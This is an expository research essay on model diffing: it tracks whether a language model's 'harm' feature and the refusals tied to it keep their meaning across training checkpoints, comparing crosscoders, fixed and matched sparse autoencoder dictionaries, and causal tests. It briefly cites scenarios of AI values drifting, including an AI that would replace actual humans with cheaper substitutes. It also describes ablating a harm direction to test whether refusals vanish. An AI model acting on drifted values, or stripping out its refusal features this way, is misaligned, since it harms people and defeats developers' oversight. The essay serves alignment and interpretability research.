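# Tracking value-relevant features across training checkpoints with model diffing and crosscoders

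## Why it matters whether learned values keep their meaning, and what a feature is

A neural network's concepts change while it trains. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints of the same language model can represent the world differently even when they give the same answers. Model diffing means finding those internal differences. One reason to do this comes from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Suppose a system learns to value or avoid something, which it identifies using its current concepts. If further training then gives it better concepts, it is unclear what the value now applies to.

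De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The states come from the agent's ontology, its model of what exists. If the agent replaces that ontology, it may face an ontological crisis, in which the utility function no longer applies to anything. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and a quantum ontology may contain no atoms. De Blanc proposed finding a map φ from each new state to the old states it most resembles, then scoring the new state s by the old utility, U(φ(s)). The best map is the one under which each model most accurately simulates the other and predicts the same sensory data. De Blanc tried this on an agent that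 wants to stand at the right-hand end of a four-square corridor and then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end to the corresponding old end and divided the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is intractable for large ontologies.

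The corridor is an easy case because both ontologies contain a right-hand end and the agent can see when it has reached it. Scientific concepts have changed in less orderly ways. Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, recounts that ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. The modern concept excludes the Sun and the Moon and adds Earth, Uranus and Neptune, so its extension, the set of things it applies to, has both lost and gained members. Other concepts have split, as when classical mass became rest mass and relativistic mass. Anyone who had cared about "mass" would then have had to say which one they cared about.

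The running example is a feature for harm. Suppose a language model's early concept of harm covers physical injury, such as stabbings, burns and poisonings. Its developers train it to decline requests that would cause harm, and it learns to do so using that concept. Later training could widen the concept to include fraud and humiliation, narrow it to injuries suffered by the user, or split it into injury and offence. In any of these cases, the model may still decline "harmful" requests and explain itself in the same words, even though the set of requests it declines has changed.

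### The gradualist reply

De Blanc's agent can face an ontological crisis because its programmers specified its goal in one ontology and the agent then switched to another. Nobody specifies a trained network's values this way. Training shapes its values and concepts together, and on the gradualist view they also adjust together.

The best-developed version is shard theory, a theory of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions. Past reward builds up these influences, and particular contexts activate them. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and something like a value of friendship develops. *Broad picture of human values*, an independent recap, describes people as jointly learning a model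 of the world and heuristics attached to that model.

Turner compares the two pictures in *General alignment properties*. One is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent from theoretical computer science. It searches its 50 best hypotheses about the world for atomic representations of diamond and adds up what it finds. Once it favours a physics without atoms, it finds no diamond, and every plan may look equally worthless. The other is human physicists, who still care about their friends after learning quantum mechanics.

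Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how this might work in a network, using a deliberately speculative story about an AI that learns to value diamonds. The network first learns a concept of diamond by predicting data. It then receives reward for approaching diamonds, and the simplest change that increases reward is to link that concept to approaching. Prediction training continues and adds more advanced concepts, any of which might take over the diamond concept's role. But the diamond concept guided the successful decision, so reward keeps reinforcing it and does little to reinforce the other concepts. The agent never needs an exact definition of a diamond because it seeks prototypical ones. In the running example, each rewarded refusal that relied on the harm concept would strengthen the link between that concept and refusing.

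Much depends on whether the value attaches to the right concept in the first place. Nate Soares objected, in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, that such training could easily produce goals about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond. Turner agreed that this was a primary way for the story to fail, but regarded it as a research question more than a fatal flaw. Turner's open questions include whether an AI's value of being "near" diamonds still activates properly when the AI, which thought it was a single robot, learns that it is running across a server farm.

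The human evidence is also less comforting than the example of the physicists suggests. The Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* entry describes a believer who loses their faith, after which goals that came from the old view of life can seem obsolete or even meaningless. Quantum mechanics is surely a larger change to a person's picture of what exists. The difference seems to be that people don't use particle physics to identify their friends, whereas the believer's goals referred directly to something the new picture leaves out. If so, the danger to a value depends less on the size of a conceptual change than on whether it affects the concept the value uses.

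Steven Byrnes raised a different concern in the discussion of *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025). An AI that endlessly generated, selected and accumulated its own ideas would repeatedly change its ontology, and a motivation that looks robust today might not survive those changes. He held that observing the models of the time could not settle the question. A harm feature that stayed stable through ordinary training might still not survive a more drastic change, but one that changed under ordinary fine-tuning would already count against the gradualist view.

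### Two outcomes the reply leaves open

If the gradualist is right that values and concepts adjust together, a value may either follow its concept as the concept drifts or keep the meaning the developers originally intended. For example, a model whose concept of harm has shrunk to "things that users complain about" still avoids harm as it now conceives it. Its value and its concept still match, but it no longer has the value its developers wanted.

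*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay from April 2026, starts from much the same premise as the gradualists. It argues that if an agent expresses its goals in an ontology, and growing intelligence changes that ontology, the goals should change too. The essay says it would count as evidence against this if increasingly capable models preserved their literal training targets across major shifts of ontology. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth describes a grimmer version, in which human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's internal language. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would then care about its alien conception of "humans", and would readily replace the actual ones with something that took fewer resources.

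A value that keeps its intended meaning must still extend to new cases. The developers would presumably want "harm" to cover a poison that nobody had synthesised when training began. Stuart Armstrong, interviewed in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), contrasts easy extensions of a concept with hard ones. A car painted a slightly different colour is still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology it can be unclear how to extend the concept. Philosophers' theories of reference disagree about what would settle the hard cases. Researchers first have to establish whether the concept has changed at all, which is an empirical question that requires looking inside the network.

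### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. In *The world inside neural networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes the assumption that the direction represents the concept and the magnitude along it represents the concept's intensity. If the model has a harm feature with direction v, a sentence about poisoning someone should produce an activation with a large component along v, and a cake recipe should not.

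Looking at individual neurons does not reveal these directions, because networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons. They can do this by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, the activations of a layer with two neurons lie in a plane, which can hold three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto that feature's direction gives 1, and projecting it onto either of the other two gives −0.5, which the network can discard because it is negative. When two features are active at strength 1, the projection onto each of their directions is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active at once, and most features are irrelevant to most tokens.

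A sparse autoencoder exploits this. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In the simplest form, for an activation a,

f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df + c

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The encoder matrix E turns the activation into a list of numbers f, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each entry fᵢ is the activity of one latent, a unit of the dictionary. The decoder matrix D has one column dᵢ for each latent, which the latent adds, scaled by fᵢ, to the reconstruction â; b and c are constant offsets. The loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty, weighted by λ, for using many latents or using them strongly. The penalty multiplies each activity by the length of its decoder vector because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate,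 without becoming any sparser. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2024) treats this autoencoder as a special case of the crosscoder, which can take input from several layers or several models at once.

A latent is the dictionary's estimate of a feature, and the estimate depends on choices unrelated to the language model, such as the dictionary's size. A small dictionary may have one latent for harm where a larger one has separate latents for violence, fraud and self-injury.

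When training ends, a latent has no name, only a number in a list. To label it, researchers gather the passages on which it fires most strongly, and a person or another language model writes a short description of what the passages share. A more careful procedure then tests whether the description predicts where the latent fires in new text. Labels based only on the strongest examples can mislead. For example, a latent might be labeled "harm" because of twenty passages about assault, even though it also fires weakly on passages about surgery and contact sports. Latents from two checkpoints can therefore share a label but fire on different kinds of text.

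### From a feature for harm to a value about harm

Steering and ablation test what a direction does. Steering adds the direction v to the activations a as the model runs, replacing a with a + αv, where α is the chosen strength. The direction can be a latent's decoder vector or can be computed directly from examples. Goodfire describes the usual method for truthfulness, which is to average the model's representations of several true statements and subtract the average for similar false ones. A harm direction would be the average over harmful requests minus the average over closely matched harmless ones. Ablation removes the component of a along v, replacing a with a − (a·v)v when v has length 1.

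If steering along the harm direction makes the model refuse to give a cake recipe, the direction can cause refusals. Ablation is a better test of whether the model normally relies on the direction, because it shows whether the model starts to help with poisonings once the direction is removed. Both tests can mislead, since strong steering can push activations into regions the model never reaches by itself, and other features may have the same effect after an ablation.

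*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 alignment papers, found that most never define values and rely on "preferences" instead. Richard Ngo, in *Value systematization*, defines values as concepts that an agent considers intrinsically or terminally desirable, but no current method can determine from a network's activations which concepts meet that definition. A workable standard is to call a feature value-relevant if it represents something a model could pursue, avoid or judge by, such as harm, honesty or a kind of character, and if an intervention has shown that it affects the model's choices.

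If a latent fires on news reports of violence but removing it leaves every refusal in place, it is part of the model's knowledge of harm. It has not been shown to be part of anything the model values. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes "persona vectors", which are internal representations of traits such as sycophancy and maliciousness. These have the right sort of content, but they would count as value-relevant only if intervening on them changed the model's behavior. This standard is weaker than Ngo's definition. If a model avoided harm only because it expected disapproval, its harm feature would still meet the standard.

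### Where in training a feature can move

Training a language model usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces the base model and most of its concepts. Continued pretraining keeps the same task but changes the text, for instance to medical papers or computer code. Fine-tuning, in its common, narrower sense, trains the model on examples of the answers its developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores.

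A concept of harm would thus form mostly in pretraining, and refusals would attach to it afterwards. This order matters for the gradualist reply because, in Turner's story, prediction training and reward happen together, so reward can keep the value attached to its concept while other concepts develop. Developers commonly run the stages one after another. If someone continues pretraining a finished assistant on medical text, its concept of harm may shift without any reward for refusals to keep them attached to it.

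Some changes between checkpoints will be harmless. For example, the direction for harm may rotate while later layers adjust to read the new direction, so that the same sentences activate it and the same refusals follow. Migration, a change in what the feature fires on or in what it does, would matter for the model's values. For some time, research with sparse autoencoders provided little evidence about these changes because it mostly focused on fully trained models, as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) points out.

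The idea of examining the changes directly predates these tools. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, OpenAI's Clarity team first described the problem of model diffing in 2018. The problem was compared to software development, where engineers review what has changed since the last version. Safety auditors might likewise focus on how a model differs from one already deployed.

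## Four ways to decide that two checkpoints share a feature

When a researcher trains one dictionary on the activations of checkpoint A and another on those of checkpoint B, the two sets of latents have no shared order. Latent 4,021 might fire on descriptions of injuries at A and on French verbs at B. The researcher therefore can't compare the dictionaries the way engineers compare two versions of a program, where most lines survive in the same order.

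This happens because the loss of a sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on the order of its latents. Both the reconstruction and the penalty are sums over latents, so reordering the latents, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, changes neither. A dictionary of m latents therefore has m! orderings with the same loss, and the random initialization determines which one training produces. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) notes that two runs might learn the same dictionary and still number it differently. In practice, two runs on the same model also learn partly different latents.

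A researcher therefore needs some other reason to call two latents the same. With a crosscoder, features are treated as the same if they are active on the same inputs, and with a fixed dictionary, if they have the same direction. Researchers can also train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and match latents afterwards by either criterion, or initialize each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one and match latents by index.

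### Crosscoders: active on the same inputs

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for both checkpoints. Let aᴬ(x) and aᴮ(x) be the activations that the two checkpoints compute at the same layer for the same input x. The crosscoder reads both, computes one list of latent activities f(x), and rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder:

f(x) = ReLU(Eᴬaᴬ(x) + Eᴮaᴮ(x) + b)

âᴬ(x) = Dᴬf(x) + cᴬ

âᴮ(x) = Dᴮf(x) + cᴮ

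loss = ‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Lindsey and colleagues proposed this loss, written here with an explicit sparsity weight λ like the one in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). A third checkpoint needs a third encoder and decoder. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses one decoder per training stage and cautions that a crosscoder's features only approximate the network's own.

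Latent i has a single activity fᵢ(x) on each input, shared by both checkpoints, so it cannot be active for B but inactive for A. Only the decoder vectors dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ can differ, in length or direction. By this criterion, two checkpoints share a feature if one activation pattern fits both. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a network and so treated a feature as the same if it kept its direction. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder across the layers of an 18-layer model, most decoder directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, even where their norms stayed large. A rule that required the same direction could have split such features into several.

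After training, researchers sort the latents by comparing the two decoder norms. Minder and colleagues use

Δᵢ = ½ (1 + (‖dᵢᴮ‖ − ‖dᵢᴬ‖) / max(‖dᵢᴬ‖, ‖dᵢᴮ‖))

which is 0 if only A's decoder uses the latent, 1 if only B's does, and 0.5 if the norms are equal. They count values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and values within 0.1 of either end as exclusive. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out, nothing in the standard training procedure enforces exclusivity. Researchers infer it afterwards from the norms.

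The loss encourages latents to be exclusive to one checkpoint because its penalty adds the norms of the two decoder vectors. An alternative is to penalize the norm of the concatenated vectors, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²). If B's decoder vector has norm 1 and A's has norm 0.1, A's vector adds 0.1 to the sum of norms but only 0.005 to the concatenated norm. Adding the norms thus pushes small decoder vectors to zero, which gives cleaner exclusive latents. It can also erase a vector that A uses, which is one of the known artefacts of this loss.

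### Fixed dictionaries: the same direction

The simplest fixed dictionary is a sparse autoencoder trained on checkpoint A and then applied unchanged to B. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, instead train one on activations pooled from a base model and all its reinforcement learning checkpoints, so that a direction which appears late in training can still get its own latent. Either way, the encoder and decoder stay frozen, and latent i has the same decoder vector at every checkpoint. Only its activity can change. For N inputs, Du and colleagues compute

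mᵢ(t) = (1/N) Σₓ fᵢ(x, t)

driftᵢ = mᵢ(T) − mᵢ(0)

where fᵢ(x, t) is the latent's activity on input x at checkpoint t, and T is the last checkpoint. If the drift is positive, they call the feature amplified; if it is negative, suppressed. They also record the firing rate, the fraction of inputs on which the latent is active.

This method assumes that a direction means the same thing at both checkpoints. That is reasonable when B is A after a little fine-tuning, because most of the weights have hardly changed, but much less safe across the whole of pretraining. Lindsey and colleagues similarly suspect that crosscoders become preferable as fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining.

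### Separate dictionaries: matched afterwards

The third approach trains a dictionary on each checkpoint independently and then looks for pairs. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, compare activation patterns. They run both checkpoints on the same 20,000 token positions and compute the correlation between latent i at A and latent j at B:

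r(i, j) = Σₓ (fᵢᴬ(x) − f̄ᵢᴬ)(fⱼᴮ(x) − f̄ⱼᴮ) / √(Σₓ (fᵢᴬ(x) − f̄ᵢᴬ)² · Σₓ (fⱼᴮ(x) − f̄ⱼᴮ)²)

where f̄ is a latent's mean activity. The alternative is to compare decoder vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(i, j) = dᵢᴬ · dⱼᴮ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

Either formula gives the similarity between each latent at A and each latent at B. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total similarity. Stecher and colleagues accept a pair only if r is at least 0.5. They call an accepted pair stable, an unmatched latent at A dead, and an unmatched latent at B newly born.

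Because the algorithm maximises the total correlation, a latent's partner can depend on other latents. Suppose A has latents for injury and insult, and B has latents for harm and violence. Injury correlates at 0.67 with harm and 0.60 with violence, while insult correlates at 0.65 with harm and 0.10 with violence. Injury's best match is harm, but pairing them would leave insult with violence, for a total of 0.77. The algorithm instead pairs injury with violence and insult with harm, for a total of 1.25.

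Researchers who use cosines have tried several other rules. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tries three, which match a latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary if the two are close enough, match only latents that are each other's nearest neighbours, or pair off the most similar latents first. It tries thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and mainly uses mutual nearest neighbours with a threshold of 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is stricter. It runs Hungarian matching separately on the encoders and the decoders, and counts a pair only if both matchings choose it and both cosines pass the threshold. The pairing rule may matter less than the threshold and the measure of similarity. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced a nearest-neighbour rule with Hungarian matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%, although their dictionaries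 all came from one model.

There is some disagreement about whether it matters if latents are matched by their activations or by their decoders. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched dictionaries of an image model both ways, using each latent's average activity on 50,000 images as its activation pattern. Both matchings ranked the competing dictionary-learning methods identically on all three measures of consistency. This suggests that the ranking does not depend on the matching method, but individual latents may still have been paired differently. The study also compared dictionaries of only one model, whereas two checkpoints may represent the same property in different directions. In that case, a low cosine similarity between decoders is weak evidence that the property has changed.

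Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, found that decoder cosines could be nearly useless for comparing checkpoints. Yang saved a sparse autoencoder at several points in its own training, while the language model it described stayed frozen. Matched decoder vectors from consecutive saves had cosines of at least 0.984, and even the random starting dictionary matched the finished one at 0.895. Matched activation patterns, however, started at a similarity of only 0.13 to their final form and rose to 1.0. Yang attributes the high cosines partly to decoder vectors moving little during training, and partly to a dictionary with many more latents than dimensions having a close match for any direction. The second explanation looks wrong at this size, because Yang's dictionary had 2,048 latents in 768 dimensions, and the closest of 2,048 random directions to a given one would have a cosine of only about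 0.12. More likely, the decoder vectors stayed near their starting points while the encoder learned when each latent should fire. This would not make independently trained dictionaries look alike, but decoder cosines could mislead when one dictionary is initialized from another.

### Inherited dictionaries: the same lineage

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) match features by their index in a sparse autoencoder. They train an autoencoder on the first checkpoint's activations, continue training a copy of it on the second checkpoint's activations, and repeat this for each later checkpoint. Each later autoencoder needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. Latent 17 at one checkpoint counts as the successor of latent 17 at the previous checkpoint, even if it now fires on different inputs.

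The method relies on activations changing gradually. Xu and colleagues prove that a single training step moves an activation by less than ε if the learning rate is below ε/(LG), where G bounds the size of the gradient and L bounds how fast activations change with the weights. But saved checkpoints can be thousands of steps apart, and the bound on the total movement grows with every step.

If two latents share a number, the later one descends from the earlier one, but its meaning may have changed. To check, Xu and colleagues read the inputs that activate each latent most strongly. Some latents keep the same token throughout, some shift to a different token or a broader concept, and others begin as noise and acquire a meaning. Du and colleagues object that the method is poorly suited to finding new features because every latent inherits from a predecessor.

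### Checking for the same effect

None of these criteria mentions what a feature does. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a causal similarity for this purpose. Let F be the part of the model that turns the activation a(x) into an output. Removing latent i changes the output by

eᵢ(x) = F(a(x) − fᵢ(x)dᵢ) − F(a(x))

The causal similarity of latents i and j is the average of eᵢ(x) · eⱼ(x) over inputs, divided by √(average ‖eᵢ(x)‖² · average ‖eⱼ(x)‖²). It is 1 if, on every input, removing latent i changes the output in the same way as removing latent j, up to a constant scale factor.

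Suvorikova and colleagues show what this depends on when the changes are small and F acts like a fixed matrix J. In that case

causal similarity = ρ(i, j) × cos(Jdᵢ, Jdⱼ)

ρ(i, j) = average(fᵢfⱼ) / √(average(fᵢ²) · average(fⱼ²))

ρ measures how much the two latents fire together, and the cosine compares their effects when they do. The original definition covers two dictionaries for one model. Two checkpoints have different later layers, so the natural extension compares Jᴬdᵢ with Jᴮdⱼ.

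In this approximation, causal similarity cannot exceed ρ because a cosine is at most 1. Two latents that fire on entirely different inputs score 0 even if each makes the model refuse. A researcher can separate a feature's effect from its activation pattern by steering each checkpoint along its own direction, on the same prompts and at matched strengths, and comparing the results.

Another check is to put a feature's old direction into a later checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues did this with 51 long-lived latents of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They replaced each latent's final decoder vector with its vector from step 1,000 of 143,000, changing nothing else. This raised the model's prediction loss by 0.96 nats (the usual unit of that loss), while removing the latents raised it by 0.90. The latents' activation patterns had largely settled by step 1,000, but the final model could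 not use the old directions.

### An example: the concept widens

The harm feature from the running example shows how much the four methods can disagree. Of ten inputs, 1 to 4 describe injuries, 5 and 6 contain insults, and 7 to 10 are harmless. The harm feature fires at strength 1 on inputs 1 to 4 at checkpoint A, and on inputs 1 to 6 at checkpoint B. Its direction is the same unit vector v at both checkpoints, and the model represents nothing else. The example also assumes that the dictionaries recover the feature perfectly, that every decoder vector in use has length 1, and that the penalty doesn't shrink activities or decoder vectors, although in practice it would.

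*Matching by correlation.* The mean activities are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two latents fire together on four inputs out of ten. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.16, and each variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The correlation is 0.16/0.24 = 0.67, above the threshold of 0.5, so the feature counts as stable. Matching by decoder cosine also counts it as stable, and more clearly, since the cosine is 1.

With a fixed dictionary, the latent for v stays the same and its firing rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The drift is +0.2, so the feature counts as amplified.

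*A crosscoder.* Four solutions are worth comparing. The loss of each is its squared error plus λ times its penalty.

| Solution | Penalty | Squared error | Active latents, summed over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared latent on 1–4, B-only latent on 5–6 | 4×2 + 2×1 = 10 | 0 | 6 |
| One shared latent on 1–6 | 6×2 = 12 | 2 | 6 |
| One shared latent on 1–4 | 4×2 = 8 | 2 | 4 |
| A-only latent on 1–4, B-only latent on 1–6 | 4×1 + 6×1 = 10 | 0 | 10 |

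A single latent active on inputs 1 to 6 adds v to A's reconstruction of the two insults, which produces an error of 2. The shared latent plus a B-only latent avoids that error at a lower penalty. The encoder can produce both latents. The shared one reads the component of A's activation along v, and the B-only one reads B's component minus A's, which is 1 on the insults and 0 elsewhere. The researcher would then report an unchanged concept of injury and a new concept of insult.

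This verdict is more fragile than the others. If λ is above 1, ignoring the insults and keeping one latent on inputs 1 to 4 gives a lower loss. With a limited number of latents, the crosscoder may also have none left for a rare exclusive feature, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the standard training objective favours shared features. The last row of the table has the same loss as the first, although a researcher would read it as one concept vanishing and another replacing it. Minder and colleagues describe this tie in general form and remedy it by limiting the number of active latents instead of penalising their size, which favours the shared solution, here by 6 to 10.

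With *an inherited dictionary*, the latent already has the right direction and keeps the same number. If insults activate the latent only weakly, someone who reads only its strongest examples could miss them.

*Causal similarity.* ρ is 4/√(4 × 6) = 0.82. If the later layers have not changed, the causal similarity is also 0.82, even though the feature has the same effect whenever it fires.

All of these verdicts describe the same change, a real migration that could alter which requests the model declines. "Stable" is the most misleading, and the threshold lets it apply even to quite large changes. The harm feature could spread to seven of the ten inputs and still match at r = 0.53, failing only at eight, where r is 0.41. The test is more lenient for real features, which usually fire on a small fraction of tokens. If a rare feature keeps all its old cases and fires at equal strength on the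 new ones, r is roughly the square root of the ratio of its old firing rate to its new one, so the feature could fire on almost four times as many tokens before the match failed.

Matching consecutive checkpoints and linking the results, as Stecher and colleagues do, can miss even more change. If the feature grows from four inputs to six and then to eight, the correlations are 0.67 and 0.61 and both steps pass, but the first and last checkpoints fail when compared directly.

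A different weakness of the firing rate is that it can stay the same when a feature starts firing on different inputs. Suppose B's harm feature stops firing on inputs 3 and 4 and starts firing on 5 and 6. Half of the inputs it fires on are new, but its firing rate and mean activity both stay at 0.4, so the drift is zero. Matching by correlation gives r = 0.17 and would catch this change. Lindsey and colleagues suggest another comparison that would also catch it, which is to apply the fixed dictionary to each input and list where its latents fire at B but not at A.

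### The reverse: the direction turns

Suppose instead that the feature fires at strength 1 on inputs 1 to 4 at both checkpoints, but its direction turns by 90 degrees, from v to a perpendicular unit vector w. Suvorikova and colleagues prove more generally that two latents can have identical activation patterns and perpendicular decoders, or identical decoders and never fire on the same input, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly.

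The correlation is now 0.24/0.24 = 1, so the feature is perfectly stable. But the decoder cosine is 0, so a researcher who matched features by direction would report that this one had disappeared and an unrelated one had appeared.

A fixed dictionary trained on A contains the direction v but not w. Its harm latent fires at a rate of 0.4 at A and 0 at B, so the concept seems to have disappeared. A dictionary trained on pooled activations would contain both directions. One latent's firing rate would fall from 0.4 to 0 while another's rose from 0 to 0.4, which would look like a replacement unless the researcher noticed that the two latents fire on the same inputs.

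A crosscoder needs only one latent on inputs 1 to 4, with v as its decoder vector at A and w at B. The penalty is 4×2 = 8 and the error is zero, so the feature is shared. Two exclusive latents would again have the same total penalty, 4 + 4 = 8. Sorting by decoder norm does not detect the change in direction because both vectors have length 1, but a researcher can find it by computing the angle between v and w.

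With an inherited dictionary, the result depends on how fast the direction turns. If it turns by 10 degrees between saved checkpoints, the old encoder still responds at 98% of full strength each time, and retraining can keep up. After nine such steps, the latent has turned the full 90 degrees and kept the same index. If the whole turn happens between two checkpoints, the old encoder doesn't respond to w at all. The latent would probably stop activating, and another latent might take over.

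The effect of this change on the model's values depends on the later layers. If they have adjusted to use w, then Jᴮw equals Jᴬv, the causal similarity is 1, and the change is only a rotation. If they have not adjusted, the model may still recognise injuries but no longer refuse because of them. Correlation and the crosscoder's norms are the same in both cases, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

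Correlation classifies both the widened concept and the turned direction as "stable", although only the widened concept now covers new cases. A dictionary trained on A alone classifies the widened concept as "amplified" and the turned direction as "disappeared", which is the more alarming label even though the rotation may be harmless. The crosscoder does best on these examples if the tie breaks towards sharing, because it then separates the new cases from the old ones and represents the turned direction as a single feature.

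### Splits, and what each method can miss

Concepts can also split. Suppose that A uses the direction v for both injuries and insults, on inputs 1 to 6, while B uses v only for injuries and a new direction w for insults. One-to-one matching would pair A's harm latent with B's injury latent, at r = 0.67, and classify the insult latent as new. A fixed dictionary trained on A would show harm being suppressed, with its firing rate falling from 0.6 to 0.4. A crosscoder could use two shared latents, one for each kind of harm. Their identical decoder vectors at A would be the only sign that A did not distinguish the two kinds.

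Suvorikova and colleagues let a latent match several others. They weight each latent by its average squared activity, then use optimal transport to distribute the weights of one dictionary over the latents of the other with the least total mismatch. If the harm latent and its two successors are considered alone, 4/6 of its weight goes to injury and 2/6 to insult. In a full dictionary, the matching also involves other latents, so the shares are less clean. A split may also reflect the dictionary's size rather than a change in the model.

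The table below gives the usual verdict of each method, assuming accurate dictionaries and a crosscoder that shares latents where it can.

| Change from A to B | Crosscoder | Fixed dictionary | Matched by correlation | Matched by decoder cosine | Inherited dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on more cases | Registers: shared latent plus B-only latent | Registers as amplification | Misses moderate growth | Misses | Same number; visible only in the examples |
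| Swaps some cases for others at the same firing rate | Registers: shared latent plus one exclusive to each side | Averages miss it; input-by-input comparison registers it | Registers large swaps as death and birth | Misses | Same number; visible only in the examples |
| Fires more strongly on the same cases | Registers: longer decoder vector at B | Registers: higher mean, same firing rate | Misses | Misses | Same number; higher activity |
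| Direction turns, same cases | Norms miss it; angle between decoders registers it | Registers as disappearance, or as replacement if pooled | Misses | Registers as death and birth | Registers gradual turns; may lose the feature in sudden ones |
| One concept splits in two | Two shared latents; visible only in A's decoders | Registers as suppression, plus a new latent if pooled | One stable latent, one birth | One stable latent, one birth | One half keeps the number; the other may be missed |
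| New concept appears | Registers as a B-only latent, if there is one to spare | Misses if trained on A alone; can register it if pooled | Registers as a birth | Registers as a birth | Misses unless an existing latent takes it up |
| Same cases and direction, but a different effect on behaviour | Misses; needs steering or ablation | Misses; needs steering or ablation | Misses; needs steering or ablation | Misses; needs steering or ablation | Misses; needs steering or ablation |

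## Crosscoder comparisons of a base model and its fine-tuned version

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on middle-layer activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared decoder norms, the latents fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand belonged only to the base model, a similar number belonged only to the fine-tuned model, and the two models shared the remaining 99%.

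Some of the exclusive latents made sense. For example, a few exclusive to the base model fired on conversations in which an assistant behaved in ways Anthropic trains Claude to avoid. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether each shared latent's decoder vectors pointed in the same direction in both models. Almost all did, which suggests that fine-tuning left most of the model's concepts unchanged. But for a few thousand latents, the two vectors had a very low or negative correlation. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate these latents in depth.

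### Shared latents with different directions

This small group of latents matters most for whether a model's values keep their meaning. Each one fires on the same inputs in both models but adds a different vector to each. The difference is a harmless rotation if the later layers have adjusted to it. That is plausible over the whole of pretraining, but fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less. The fine-tuned model's later layers probably still respond to most directions as the base model's do. If so, a vector that points in a different direction will have a different effect.

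Suppose one of these latents fires on requests for poison recipes. In the base model, its vector might represent a dangerous subject, which helps predict the next words of a crime novel. In the fine-tuned model, its vector might cause a refusal. The latent would have the same label and similar norms in both models, and the crosscoder would count it as shared, even though fine-tuning had changed its role from representing a subject to affecting how the model responds to a request.

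A less interesting explanation is that a "shared" latent could join two features that have nothing in common except the inputs on which they fire. A crosscoder doesn't require a latent's two vectors to represent the same concept. If the base model represents danger on exactly the same inputs where the fine-tuned model represents an intention to decline, one latent can represent both, and the original loss is no higher than with two exclusive latents.

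Steering the fine-tuned model with the base model's vector could help distinguish these cases. If the vector still makes the model write about danger, the later layers have not adjusted, and the fine-tuned model's own vector must be doing something else. If the base model's vector no longer has any effect but the fine-tuned model's vector makes the model write about danger, the feature has only rotated.

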